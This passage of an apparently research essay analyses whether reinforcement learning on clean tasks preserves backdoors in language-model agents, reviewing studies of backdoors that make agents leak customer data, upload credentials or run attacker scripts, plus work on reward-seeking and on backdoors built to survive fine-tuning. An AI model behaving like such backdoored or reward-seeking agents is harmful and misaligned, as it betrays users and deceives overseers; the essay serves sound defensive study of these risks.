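In every condition, the Price estimate of the total change, averaged over the three runs, was within 0.016 of the measured change. A second experiment tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 steps of training on maths problems. Training changed only later layers, so the feature scores of a given response could not change. Features that initially correlated with correct answers mostly became more active, and those that correlated with wrong answers mostly became less active. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02.

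These results are impressive, but the Price equation is true by definition, so the experiments test only whether a limited number of samples can estimate its terms accurately. Calculating ω also requires the model after the update, so Soubki and colleagues call the method accounting rather than forecasting. Using it to attribute a change in the ASR to selection requires knowing the trigger and sampling responses to it, which a developer who has unknowingly inherited a backdoor cannot do.

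### What more varied training might favour

Real training runs combine many environments, which are kinds of task with their own rewards, such as maths, coding and web search. A behaviour may help in some environments but not others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts accordingly.

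*Physics of RL* gives a possible mechanism. In its toy model, each rollout uses either reward-seeking reasoning or task-specific habits, and each improves with use. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more effective and the habits do not improve too quickly, or if it improves fast enough to overtake them. Adding environments helps reward-seeking when its progress in one carries over to others, while the habits have to develop separately in each. Reward-seeking can then win from a lower starting rate.

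The essay says that some of its assumptions are unrealistic. For example, in its model, getting better at a task through local habits does not help the reward-seeking approach at all, which seems unlikely in practice.

Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning promotes reward-seeking at all. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another, and found that versions from later in training more often chose what the grader would reward. vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. That is only one attempt, with a different model, and neither experiment directly tests the prediction about variety.

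If the prediction also holds for backdoors, varied training should favour those that help with many kinds of task. An example would be a tool that returns correct answers to all sorts of questions, provided the trigger appears in those environments. A backdoor that helps with only one kind of problem would have fewer chances to be reinforced and face more competition from general skills.

### Does reinforcement learning create behaviours or select them?

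All of this treats training as changing how common existing behaviours are. Two papers from April 2025 support that view of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given many. This suggests that training made successful approaches more common without adding many new ones, and that the models lost some.

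*Echo Chamber* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes experiments on small models trained from scratch, so the contents of the pretraining data were known exactly. The data included maths solutions in several distinct formats, some written as code and others in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning quickly made one format dominant and nearly eliminated the others. Which one dominated depended partly on the size of the model. A backdoor in one of the other formats might disappear along with that format, even if the backdoor itself had no effect on the reward.

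ProRL (2025) is the main counterexample. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and found problems that the original model failed on every attempt but the trained model solved every time.

Later evidence is less clear. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) compared models before and after 100 steps of training, using the same response format and length limit. Training raised the single-attempt success rate by 7.2 percentage points in one setup. When models had 192 attempts at each hard problem and only solutions with valid reasoning counted, the gain was 10 points in that setup and 2 points in another, and neither was statistically significant. These results fit the selection view, but 100 steps are too few to test ProRL's claim about prolonged training.

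Much of this dispute does not matter for backdoors, because the behaviour is already in the weights and both sides accept that RLVR can make existing behaviours more common. It matters more for a backdoor with a measured ASR of zero. A language model gives almost every possible response some tiny probability, so a behaviour that seems absent is usually just too rare to turn up in the rollouts. Developers who want reinforcement learning to strengthen such a behaviour often have to make it more common first. For example, Reflection wanted Beam to decline questions it could not answer, but the model rarely did so on its own, so the company added examples through SFT before rewarding the behaviour.

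## What happens when the trigger never appears during reinforcement learning?

In most cases, the backdoor stays about as strong as it was. Three studies implanted backdoors in agents, then trained the agents with GRPO on tasks without the trigger. In most comparisons, the attack success rate changed by only a few percentage points. Syros and colleagues report similar results for coding agents that reason in writing.

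These results fit the theory's prediction of side effects but no direct pressure, though each study would have missed some kinds of change.

### The experiments

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter customer-service agent for an online shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to look up and change orders. When a certain passage appears in a customer record, the agent sends the customer's personal data to an outside server and then carries on with the task. They implanted the backdoor through SFT on about 4,000 clean examples and 200 poisoned ones, then ran GRPO for three passes over 200 clean tasks, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

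Zhan and colleagues added a stage of clean SFT between implanting the backdoor and reinforcement learning, as a developer adapting someone else's model might. Their coding agents, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, all had an ASR of 100% immediately after implanting. They then had 3,000 updates of SFT on successful coding sessions, followed by 150 steps of GRPO on a pool of 1,600 software tasks. A rollout received full reward for resolving the issue, partial reward for a failed patch that resembled the reference solution, and no reward if it produced no patch. The reward is not purely outcome-based, but it does not depend on whether the agent uploads credentials.

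Hu and colleagues implanted their backdoor earliest, in pretraining. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then applied SFT, preference training and GRPO on clean data. GRPO made ten passes over 200 short command-line tasks with 16 rollouts per task, or about 32,000 rollouts. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a script from the attacker. In one version the trigger is a rare string of characters, and in the other it is ordinary file paths that contain a certain company name. The team trained three models from different random seeds for each combination of model size and trigger.

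They also compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents. All their figures below are for one way, because the other produced backdoors too weak to be much use for studying later training.

| Study | Model | ASR before GRPO | ASR after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues | 7B | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3B | 8% | 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 7B | 20% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 30B | 7% | 8% |
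| Hu and colleagues, ordinary-text trigger (Pass@32) | 4B | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, rare-string trigger (Pass@32) | 4B | 13.8% | 10.5% |

### An ASR that could hardly rise

GRPO clearly changed the agent in Boisvert and colleagues' experiment, raising the share of test tasks it completed from 35.4% to 44.6% after one pass and 45.3% after three. The ASR was 99.7% after the first and second passes and 99.6% after the third. That fall is smaller than the effect of a single attempt, which is about 0.3 percentage points because the tests covered 345 attempts (115 tasks with three trials each).

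When a backdoor starts with an ASR of 99.7%, amplification can't be seen and moderate erosion is hard to detect. A loss of one unit in log-odds would cut an ASR of 20% to about 8%, but an ASR of 99.7% only to 99.2%. On 345 attempts, that is about three failures instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. A loss of two units would have lowered the ASR to about 97.8%, or seven or eight failures, and would probably have been noticeable. The experiment therefore rules out a large loss but provides little evidence about a modest one.

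Boisvert and colleagues explain the result by arguing that an outcome-based reward does not penalize a backdoor if the agent can still complete the task. This is plausible, but their experiment does not test it. The trigger was absent from the training tasks, so the reward would not have penalized even a backdoor that made the agent fail whenever the trigger appeared. They also suggest that outcome-based training may reinforce such backdoors, which the experiment does not test either.

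The backdoor also seems to have been hard to remove by other means. In a separate experiment with more heavily poisoned shop agents, the attack success rate stayed above 90% after supervised fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. The GRPO result alone is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves backdoors more than other kinds of training do.

### How much could be chance?

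Zhan and colleagues' backdoors had attack success rates (ASRs) of 7% to 20% before GRPO, so the rates could rise or fall during training. But the test was small, with each ASR based on 100 triggered prompts and one response per prompt.

The standard error of a rate *p* measured on *n* prompts is:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

An ASR of 7% on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 14%. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 3.7 points for the 30B model's change from 7% to 8%. A true fall or rise of several points could have produced the same figures.

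The study made more comparisons than these three. In the main test, the trigger appeared at a random position in the coding session, and in a second test at the first possible position. The study also tested a strengthened version of each backdoor, which the attacker had trained further before releasing the model. The table shows the ASR before and after GRPO in all twelve cases.

| Model | Backdoor | Trigger at random position | Trigger at first position |
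|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Original | 8% → 7% | 0% → 0% |
| 3B | Strengthened | 21% → 22% | 1% → 1% |
| 7B | Original | 20% → 20% | 2% → 2% |
| 7B | Strengthened | 74% → 76% | 34% → 42% |
| 30B | Original | 7% → 8% | 6% → 12% |
| 30B | Strengthened | 37% → 36% | 34% → 33% |

Two of these results look like amplification, but chance could explain both. The original 30B backdoor rose from 6% to 12% in the second test, an increase of 6 points with a standard error of 4.0. The strengthened 7B backdoor rose from 34% to 42%, an increase of 8 points with a standard error of 6.8. If GRPO had no effect, differences at least this large would appear about 14% and 24% of the time, respectively.

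This calculation treats the two sets of prompts as independent, but they were the same 100 prompts. A test that accounts for this depends on how many prompts switched in each direction, which cannot be worked out from the totals. In the case most favourable to amplification, six prompts switched to the backdoor behaviour at 30B and none switched back, and an exact test would give a probability of about 3% for a split that uneven. If eight switched to the backdoor behaviour and two switched back, the probability would be about 11%. Even the 3% result is not very surprising as the most extreme of twelve comparisons, because with twelve independent comparisons and no real effects, at least one result that extreme would turn up about 31% of the time.

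Pooling the data gives a more precise estimate of persistence. The three original backdoors in the main test succeeded 35 times out of 300 both before and after GRPO. With the strengthened versions included, successes rose from 167 to 169 out of 600, a change of 0.3 percentage points with a margin of error of roughly ±4 points. An average effect of ten points in either direction is therefore very unlikely, although individual models' rates could still have moved in opposite directions.

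Zhan and colleagues also report a result that is harder to dismiss, from an earlier version of the experiment in which the data for different stages partly overlapped. The 7B model's original backdoor rose from 51% to 70% when the trigger was at the first position. This 19-point rise is 2.8 standard errors, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time. The overlap does not obviously explain the rise, since the test prompts were the same before and after GRPO.

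There are still reasons for caution:

- It is the largest of 17 comparisons across both versions of the experiment. A standard correction for picking the largest raises the probability from 0.5% to about 9%.
- It comes from a single training run. The team saw the ASR fluctuate from checkpoint to checkpoint during SFT, and the test on 100 prompts does not measure that kind of variation.
- The same trained model rose only from 40% to 44% when the trigger was at a random position.
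- The corresponding backdoor in the main experiment stayed at 2%, though it started so much lower that this is not a close replication.

Of the 17 comparisons, nine showed a rise, five showed no change and three showed a fall of one point each. A split at least as uneven as nine to three would happen by chance about 15% of the time, and the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because many of the comparisons share a trained model. Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the increases are reproducible. Their data support persistence fairly well, but amplification only weakly.

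### Did the training change the agents much?

Persistence is more informative if the training did something substantial. An update of zero would preserve every backdoor perfectly.

By this standard, Zhan and colleagues' evidence is weaker than it first appears. On a separate benchmark of 300 software tasks, GRPO raised the number that the original 7B model solved from 20 to 27, which is within sampling noise. The 3B model solved 20 before and after GRPO, and the 30B model went from 16 to 14. The 30B model's reward rose on the training tasks, so it learned something, but it did not improve on the benchmark.

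Implanting the backdoor had also cut the number of tasks the 30B model solved from 101 to 20 before the developer's training began. A real developer would probably notice such a loss and choose a different model, and it is unclear whether a 30B model that had kept its ability would respond to GRPO in the same way. The two larger models also trained on four times as many rollouts as the 3B model, with 128 per step and about 19,200 in total.

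The 7B model's ASR stayed at 20% through 150 steps of GRPO. Continued SFT from the same starting point did little more, lowering the ASR only to 17% after another 3,100 updates on the same coding sessions. SFT on new coding sessions lowered it from 17% to 2%. What was left of the backdoor after the first round of SFT was therefore hard to remove with more of the same data, but not hard to remove in general.

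In the other two studies, GRPO did improve the agents' performance. Boisvert and colleagues' agent had a task completion rate about ten percentage points higher after GRPO, and Hu and colleagues found that their agents were much more accurate on command-line tasks after GRPO than after SFT.

### What Pass@32 hides

Hu and colleagues ran the largest test, with about 1,000 prompts and 32 responses to each. The attack success rate was usually very low right after pretraining and rose once SFT had taught the models the chat format. For example, it rose from 0.4% to 13.1% for the 4B models with the rare-string trigger.

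The pretrained models also scored close to zero on ordinary command-line requests in that format. But the format may not be the whole explanation, since one of the three 4B models with the ordinary-text trigger already had an ASR of 85% before SFT. The baseline for GRPO here is preference training, the stage just before it.

The study's main metric, Pass@32, counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 responses shows the behaviour, so it is a poor measure of how training changes the behaviour. If the rate on some prompt fell from 50% to 15%, the prompt would still count as a success more than 99% of the time. Pass@1, the share of individual responses that show the behaviour, would reflect the full drop.

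| Trigger | Size | Pass@32 after SFT | After preference training | After GRPO | Pass@1 after SFT | After preference training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6B | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7B | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 14.1% | 13.6% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4B | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
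| Rare string | 1.7B | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4B | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The backdoors look much stronger when measured per prompt than per response. With the ordinary-text trigger, the final 4B agents show the behaviour at least once on 92.7% of prompts, but in only about half of individual responses. With the rare string, they show it in fewer than one response in fifty.

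By both Pass@1 and Pass@32, GRPO lowered the ASR in five of the six rows and raised it slightly in the sixth. For the 1.7B models with the ordinary-text trigger, Pass@32 fell by 7% in relative terms, while Pass@1 fell by a fifth. The difference was larger in an additional 1.7B model, trained with less poison and the rare-string trigger. GRPO lowered its Pass@32 from 29.4% to 20.8% and its Pass@1 from 5.2% to 2.2%, so the backdoor behaviour became less than half as common, although this is a single run. The paper's summary, that GRPO sometimes lowers the ASR modestly, is fair for most of the models but not for this one.

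Comparing the two measures also gives some idea of where the loss occurs. The 4B models with the rare-string trigger produced the behaviour in 2.3% of responses on average. If that chance were the same for every prompt, just over half of the prompts would show the behaviour within 32 responses, but only 13.8% did. The behaviour must therefore be concentrated in a minority of prompts, where it appears in roughly 17% of responses. After GRPO, there were fewer such prompts, but the behaviour still appeared in about 17% of responses to them. GRPO seems to have reduced the range of prompts on which the backdoor worked, with little effect on its strength where it still worked.

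These falls are small but probably real. Over three models with 1,000 prompts each, the drop from 13.8% to 10.5% is about four standard errors, and the lowest, middle and highest ASR among the three models all fell. The slight rise for the 4B models with the ordinary-text trigger is less convincing, because the lowest ASR rose from 82.5% to 87.9% while the middle and highest fell by less than a point.

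The opposite change occurred in a 4B model with very little poison in its pretraining data. It showed the backdoor behaviour on about 3 of 1,000 prompts before GRPO and 14 afterwards. Taken alone, a rise that large is unlikely to be sampling error. But the figure had been about 6 after SFT, and the run used one seed, so Hu and colleagues attributed the irregular pattern to noise. The run would be worth repeating because it is the closest example in these studies of a dormant backdoor growing without its trigger.

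### Larger models kept stronger backdoors in one study

In Hu and colleagues' models, the final ASR rose steeply with model size. With the ordinary-text trigger, Pass@32 after GRPO was 13.1% at 0.6B, 51.9% at 1.7B and 92.7% at 4B. With the rare string, it was 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. All sizes saw the same amount of text and the same share of poison, so the larger models did not have more chances to learn the backdoor. Hu and colleagues hypothesize that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training.

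Most of this trend was in place before reinforcement learning began. After SFT, the figures for the ordinary-text trigger were already 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0%. GRPO's effect is clearer from the share of its previous ASR that each model kept. From smallest to largest, the models kept 54%, 58% and 76% of their Pass@32 ASR through GRPO with the rare string, and 85%, 93% and 102% with the ordinary-text trigger.

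Larger models lost less during GRPO, but they also had stronger backdoors to begin with, and strong backdoors may survive better at any size. The study cannot separate the effect of size from that of initial strength. Individual models also varied a great deal. The three 1.7B models with the ordinary-text trigger ended at ASRs between 24% and 84%, though they differed only in their random seeds.

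Zhan and colleagues' results do not show the same trend. Their original backdoors ended at 7%, 20% and 8% in the 3B, 7B and 30B models. This is not strong evidence against an effect of size, because the 30B model was damaged and the 3B model received less GRPO. Boisvert and colleagues applied GRPO to only one model size.

### How well does "no direct pressure" explain the results?

The prediction applies only if the backdoor behaviour is also absent from the training rollouts, since a backdoor can activate without its trigger. The available figures suggest that this was very rare. Hu and colleagues' models showed the behaviour in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without the trigger, which would be about 19 of their 32,000 rollouts. Zhan and colleagues found no false activations on 100 clean prompts at any point during GRPO. The true rate could still be as high as about 3%, so training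 could have put some direct pressure on the backdoor in their experiment, but there is no sign that it did.

The theory does not predict the size of the side effects. Expressing them as changes in log-odds makes the studies easier to compare. For backdoors with an ASR above 1% per response, the change over a whole GRPO run ranges from a loss of about 0.9, in the 1.7B model with less poison, to a gain of about 0.8, in the 7B model whose ASR rose from 51% to 70%. Most changes are smaller than 0.3. By comparison, the direct pressure of 0.05 per step in the earlier worked example would add up to 7.5 over 150 steps. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, where the behaviour did occur in the rollouts and earned more reward, it became far more common.

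None of the three studies repeated its training with the trigger present, so they cannot show that the backdoors survived because the trigger was absent. The backdoors might also have survived GRPO on triggered tasks, particularly in Boisvert and colleagues' shop, where the agent can leak the data and still complete the task.

Developers also cannot assume that the trigger will be absent from their own tasks. A rare string probably will not appear, but a trigger made of ordinary file paths could in a realistic training environment. If it did, an agent that ran the attacker's script instead of doing its task would usually lose reward, and GRPO could start to weaken the backdoor directly.

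The trigger's absence cannot fully explain why GRPO had only small side effects on the backdoor. The trigger was also absent from the clean SFT that Zhan and colleagues ran before GRPO, yet that stage cut the 7B model's ASR from 100% to 20%, a loss of roughly five units of log-odds or more. Their analysis of gradients covers only the SFT stage, so it does not explain the difference.

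## Why might reinforcement learning disturb a backdoor less than supervised fine-tuning?

In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, GRPO affected the backdoor much less than clean SFT did, possibly because reinforcement learning generally disturbs old behaviour less. There is good evidence of this for ordinary skills, and researchers have proposed explanations based on the model's outputs, weights and gradients. But no study has compared the two kinds of training fairly on a backdoor, and the amount of training in Zhan and colleagues' two stages differed so much that this difference alone might explain their result.

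### Staying close to the starting model

Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, which researchers call forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under SFT and GRPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Forgetting depends on settings such as the learning rate, so they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs between new and old performance that each method reached. Models trained with GRPO learned the new task and kept nearly all their old performance, whereas similar gains with SFT came with substantial losses, especially in maths.

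One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on outputs it has just produced. Suppose a model has four possible responses to a prompt, and two of them are correct. Both correct responses earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning can make the model always answer correctly while keeping the ratio between them. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that use only one of them also makes the model always answer correctly, but it changes the model's original distribution of responses more.

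| Response | Starting model | Closest model that is always right | Model that imitates the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 40% | 67% | 0% |
| B (correct) | 20% | 33% | 100% |
| C (wrong) | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| D (wrong) | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0 | 0.51 | 1.61 |

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, policy-gradient training (the family that includes GRPO) converges to the always-correct model closest to the starting model. The proof needs conditions that neural networks do not generally meet, so it suggests that training tends toward this model but does not guarantee it.

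The theorem also covers only the prompts used in training, so it does not show that a small shift on those prompts preserves behaviour on others, such as prompts with a trigger. Shenfeld and colleagues rely on experiments for that. They trained a small image classifier to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the digit task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting under both SFT and reinforcement learning. In the language models it explained 71%.

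In the digit task, where the correct labels closest to the starting model's own outputs can be calculated, SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So reinforcement learning does not seem to have any special protective property. SFT can also reach a solution close to the starting model if it is given the right data.

If a backdoor behaves like any other previously learned behaviour, this would explain why GRPO on clean tasks leaves it mostly intact. But Shenfeld and colleagues do not explain why a larger shift on a new task damages old skills, so it is hard to say whether to expect the same relationship for a behaviour as narrow as a backdoor.

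### When does training on the model's own outputs help?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks and measured the average loss of accuracy on the others. The table shows the losses for their two larger models in percentage points. A negative loss means the model improved.

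| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
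| Qwen 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting in most cases, and a simpler algorithm without GRPO's advantage calculation caused about as little forgetting. Chen and colleagues therefore also attribute this to on-policy data. Dropping the KL penalty would probably not be enough to make GRPO erode an inherited backdoor.

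But Chen and colleagues' results raise a problem for the closest-solution explanation. In one version of SFT, they trained the model only on correct answers it had generated before training began. Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem implies that these answers come from the closest distribution that is always right, so the model should forget little. Yet when the smallest Llama model was trained this way on general knowledge, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 under GRPO. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 under GRPO. Evidently, training repeatedly on a fixed set of answers can move a model much further than the task requires. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared.

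The link between KL divergence and forgetting was also weaker in their experiments, with a correlation of 0.52, or about 27% of the variation. Ordinary SFT moved the same Llama model further than SFT on the model's own answers (48.4 against 39.3) but caused less forgetting (28.9 points against 34.6). Their KL estimates used only 100 examples, so some of the variation may be noise.

Chen and colleagues used a simulation to explore when reinforcement learning should cause less forgetting than SFT. They represented a model as a probability distribution with one peak for old knowledge and, in some cases, a second for the new task. With one peak, the objective corresponding to reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than the one corresponding to SFT, because the model could learn the task only by moving that peak. With two peaks, the reinforcement learning objective moved the second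 and left the first almost unchanged, while the SFT objective drew probability away from the first. The reinforcement learning objective also caused forgetting when the new task was far from both peaks.

A backdoor might resemble the case with two peaks, since its behaviour is separate from the model's normal work. This is only an analogy, because the simulation has no prompts and therefore no triggers. More usefully, the simulation implies that reinforcement learning on a task very unlike anything the model already does could disturb a backdoor more than existing experiments suggest.

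### Smaller changes to the weights

Another proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the weights less, or changes different ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared published models before and after training. RLVR left 36% to 92% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. In the fairest comparison, a 14-billion-parameter model was trained separately with each method to similar maths performance, and RLVR left 68.3% of the weights unchanged, compared with 18.8% for SFT.

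These percentages depend heavily on numerical precision, because a weight counted as unchanged may have had an update too small to register. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. The next number it can represent above 0.5 is about 0.504, so a change from 0.5 to 0.501 is lost in rounding. Around 0.01 the gaps are about 0.00006, so much smaller changes register.

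Two experiments support this reading. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in the more precise float32 format, every weight changed and performance stayed the same. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the threshold used. For the same published model, DeepScaleR, Zhu and colleagues report 53.8%, while Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, use a different threshold and report 77.4%.

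Zhu and colleagues' main claim is that SFT and RLVR change a model's weights in different places. Any weight matrix can be split into directions ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. SFT noticeably rotated the strongest directions, while RLVR left them almost in place and mostly changed weights that contribute little to them. When the team scrambled the structure of particular layers without changing what the model computed, the usual pattern of updates disappeared in those layers, which is good evidence that the pattern depends on the pretrained model's structure.

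If an attacker implants a backdoor through SFT, part of it may lie in these strong directions, where later reinforcement learning would not disturb it. This is speculation, because Zhu and colleagues did not study backdoors. A backdoor implanted during pretraining might be stored differently.

Later work makes the location of the changes look less important. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) froze a random 99% of a model's weights and applied RLVR to the rest. In models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, nearly all of 20 random selections of trainable weights matched or beat full training, although any two selections shared almost no weights. Training so few weights required a learning rate 100 times as high. RLVR may normally change certain weights more than others, but it can evidently improve performance without changing those particular ones.

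Wu and colleagues found that separate RLVR runs changed the weights in nearly orthogonal, or unrelated, directions, and that the share of unchanged weights fell as training continued. Zhu and colleagues' figures fit the second finding. Two models from the long ProRL runs had 36% and 38% of their weights unchanged, compared with 46% to 54% for three other models trained from the same checkpoint. Any protection a backdoor gets from unchanged weights could therefore weaken in long runs.

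The size of a weight change also doesn't reliably predict how much it affects an old behaviour. In Shenfeld and colleagues' image experiment, measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for KL divergence.

### Gradients that strengthen or weaken a backdoor

What matters for the backdoor is whether an update changes the model's response to the trigger. Zhan and colleagues approximate this for a single update. They define the backdoor loss, which is low when the model gives the backdoor behaviour a high probability on triggered inputs. The gradient of a loss is the direction in weight space that increases it fastest, so clean training moves the weights a small distance against the gradient of the clean loss. To a first approximation:

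change in backdoor loss ≈ −learning rate × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient)

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and sums the results. Clean training accidentally strengthens the backdoor when the inner product is positive and weakens it when the inner product is negative. In a model with only two weights, a backdoor gradient of (1, 2) and a clean gradient of (0.5, −1) have an inner product of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. With a learning rate of 0.01, the update raises the backdoor loss by 0.015, which weakens the backdoor slightly. If the clean gradient is (2, −1) instead, the inner product is zero and the update has no first-order effect on the backdoor.

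The formula suggests that a backdoor's survival depends on its initial strength and on how compatible its gradient is with that of clean training. To test this, Zhan and colleagues made variants of a backdoored model that differed mainly in either strength or compatibility, and gave them all the same clean SFT. Among variants with similar compatibility, the weakest backdoors ended with an ASR of 23% and the strongest with up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, those with greater compatibility generally had a higher final ASR, though not at every step.

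In Zhan and colleagues' original backdoored models, compatibility was negative at all three sizes, which fits the large losses during SFT. But the formula describes one small update, and gradients change over thousands of updates. The researchers also could not vary strength and compatibility entirely independently, and they say their analysis does not predict the effects of reinforcement learning.

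*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) separately found that backdoors whose gradients align with those of clean tasks survive fine-tuning better. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained only on new tasks, its accuracy on the original task fell to 81% and its ASR to 67%. Mixing in clean data from the original task brought accuracy back to about 88% and the ASR to 100%. This is some of the most direct evidence available that training which preserves old skills can also preserve a backdoor, although the attacker had designed this backdoor to persist and the training was SFT rather than RL.

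The same formula applies to reinforcement learning, with the gradient of its objective in place of the clean SFT gradient. On-policy reinforcement learning should have fewer side effects than SFT, because it consistently changes only features that correlate with the reward. Suppose a model starts 70% of its replies with "Sure" and 30% with "OK", and the choice doesn't affect correctness. SFT on examples that all start with "OK" will keep changing the model until it always starts with "OK" as well. In on-policy training, updates towards "Sure" and "OK" cancel on average, because the model samples each opening in proportion to its current probability.

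Examples written by someone else usually differ from the model's usual outputs in many ways unrelated to correctness. Supervised fine-tuning on them therefore makes many unnecessary changes to the model, some of which could weaken a backdoor. This seems to me the most plausible link between the forgetting results and backdoors, but confirming it would require measuring the inner product during reinforcement learning.

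### The amount of training is a rival explanation

Zhan and colleagues' experiment cannot show that GRPO is gentler than SFT, because the two stages involved very different amounts of training.

| | SFT stage | GRPO stage |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 3,000 | 150 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 throughout | 0.0000005 at its highest |
| Updates × highest learning rate | 0.15 | 0.000075 |

With common optimizers, the learning rate largely determines how far each update moves the weights. By the rough measure in the last row, SFT could have moved them 2,000 times as far as RL. An SFT stage with 150 equally small updates might also have left the backdoor intact. Learning rate did matter in the replication of *Sleeper Agents*.

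The order of the stages also matters. GRPO began after SFT had already removed the backdoor behavior that was easiest to remove, and more SFT on the same data, like GRPO, had little effect on what remained.

One comparison in the data suggests that GRPO disturbs the backdoor less than SFT. SFT raised the number of benchmark tasks that the 7B model solved from 13 to 20, and GRPO then added another seven, but only SFT reduced the ASR. However, gains this small could be chance, and because GRPO came after SFT, the order of training could also explain the difference.

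The forgetting studies are more convincing on this point. Shenfeld and colleagues tried similar learning rates for both methods and compared models with equal performance on the new task, so a smaller learning rate does not explain the advantage they found for reinforcement learning. But they measured skills such as common-sense reasoning, which a model learns throughout pretraining. A backdoor could be more fragile than these skills, because it may be learned from only a few thousand examples, or more durable, because clean data rarely contradicts it.

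Other backdoor studies do not consistently find that reinforcement learning does less damage to backdoors. Clean SFT did little damage to the backdoor in Boisvert and colleagues' shop agents, and Hu and colleagues' backdoors weakened more under GRPO than under preference training on existing replies. If on-policy data were the main protection, GRPO would be expected to weaken them less, although the amounts of training differed in that comparison too.

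### Do trained refusals survive?

Refusals offer an indirect test. Like a backdoor, refusing harmful requests is a trained response to a particular kind of input, one that seldom appears in maths or coding tasks. If RLVR on such tasks preserves refusals, it may preserve backdoors for similar reasons.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on five sets of harmful prompts. It reports that RLVR on maths and code improved reasoning while maintaining or improving safety. The study also compared the 32B RLVR models with models trained from the same starting point using SFT, but the SFT models were trained on different data, and the two groups were not matched on how much they had learned.

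Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. For a given prompt, the change in the share of safe responses depends on the covariance between safety and the weight that training gives to successful responses, much as in the Price equation. If safety and success are independent, the change is zero. However, they derive the best distribution of responses for each prompt separately, so a prompt that earns no reward automatically keeps its old responses. This leaves out the side effects of training through shared weights, which are the main question for backdoors.

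Their worst-case bound does not help much either. If a model initially answers correctly half the time and the KL penalty is weak, the bound allows the share of safe responses to change by any amount, up to 100 percentage points.

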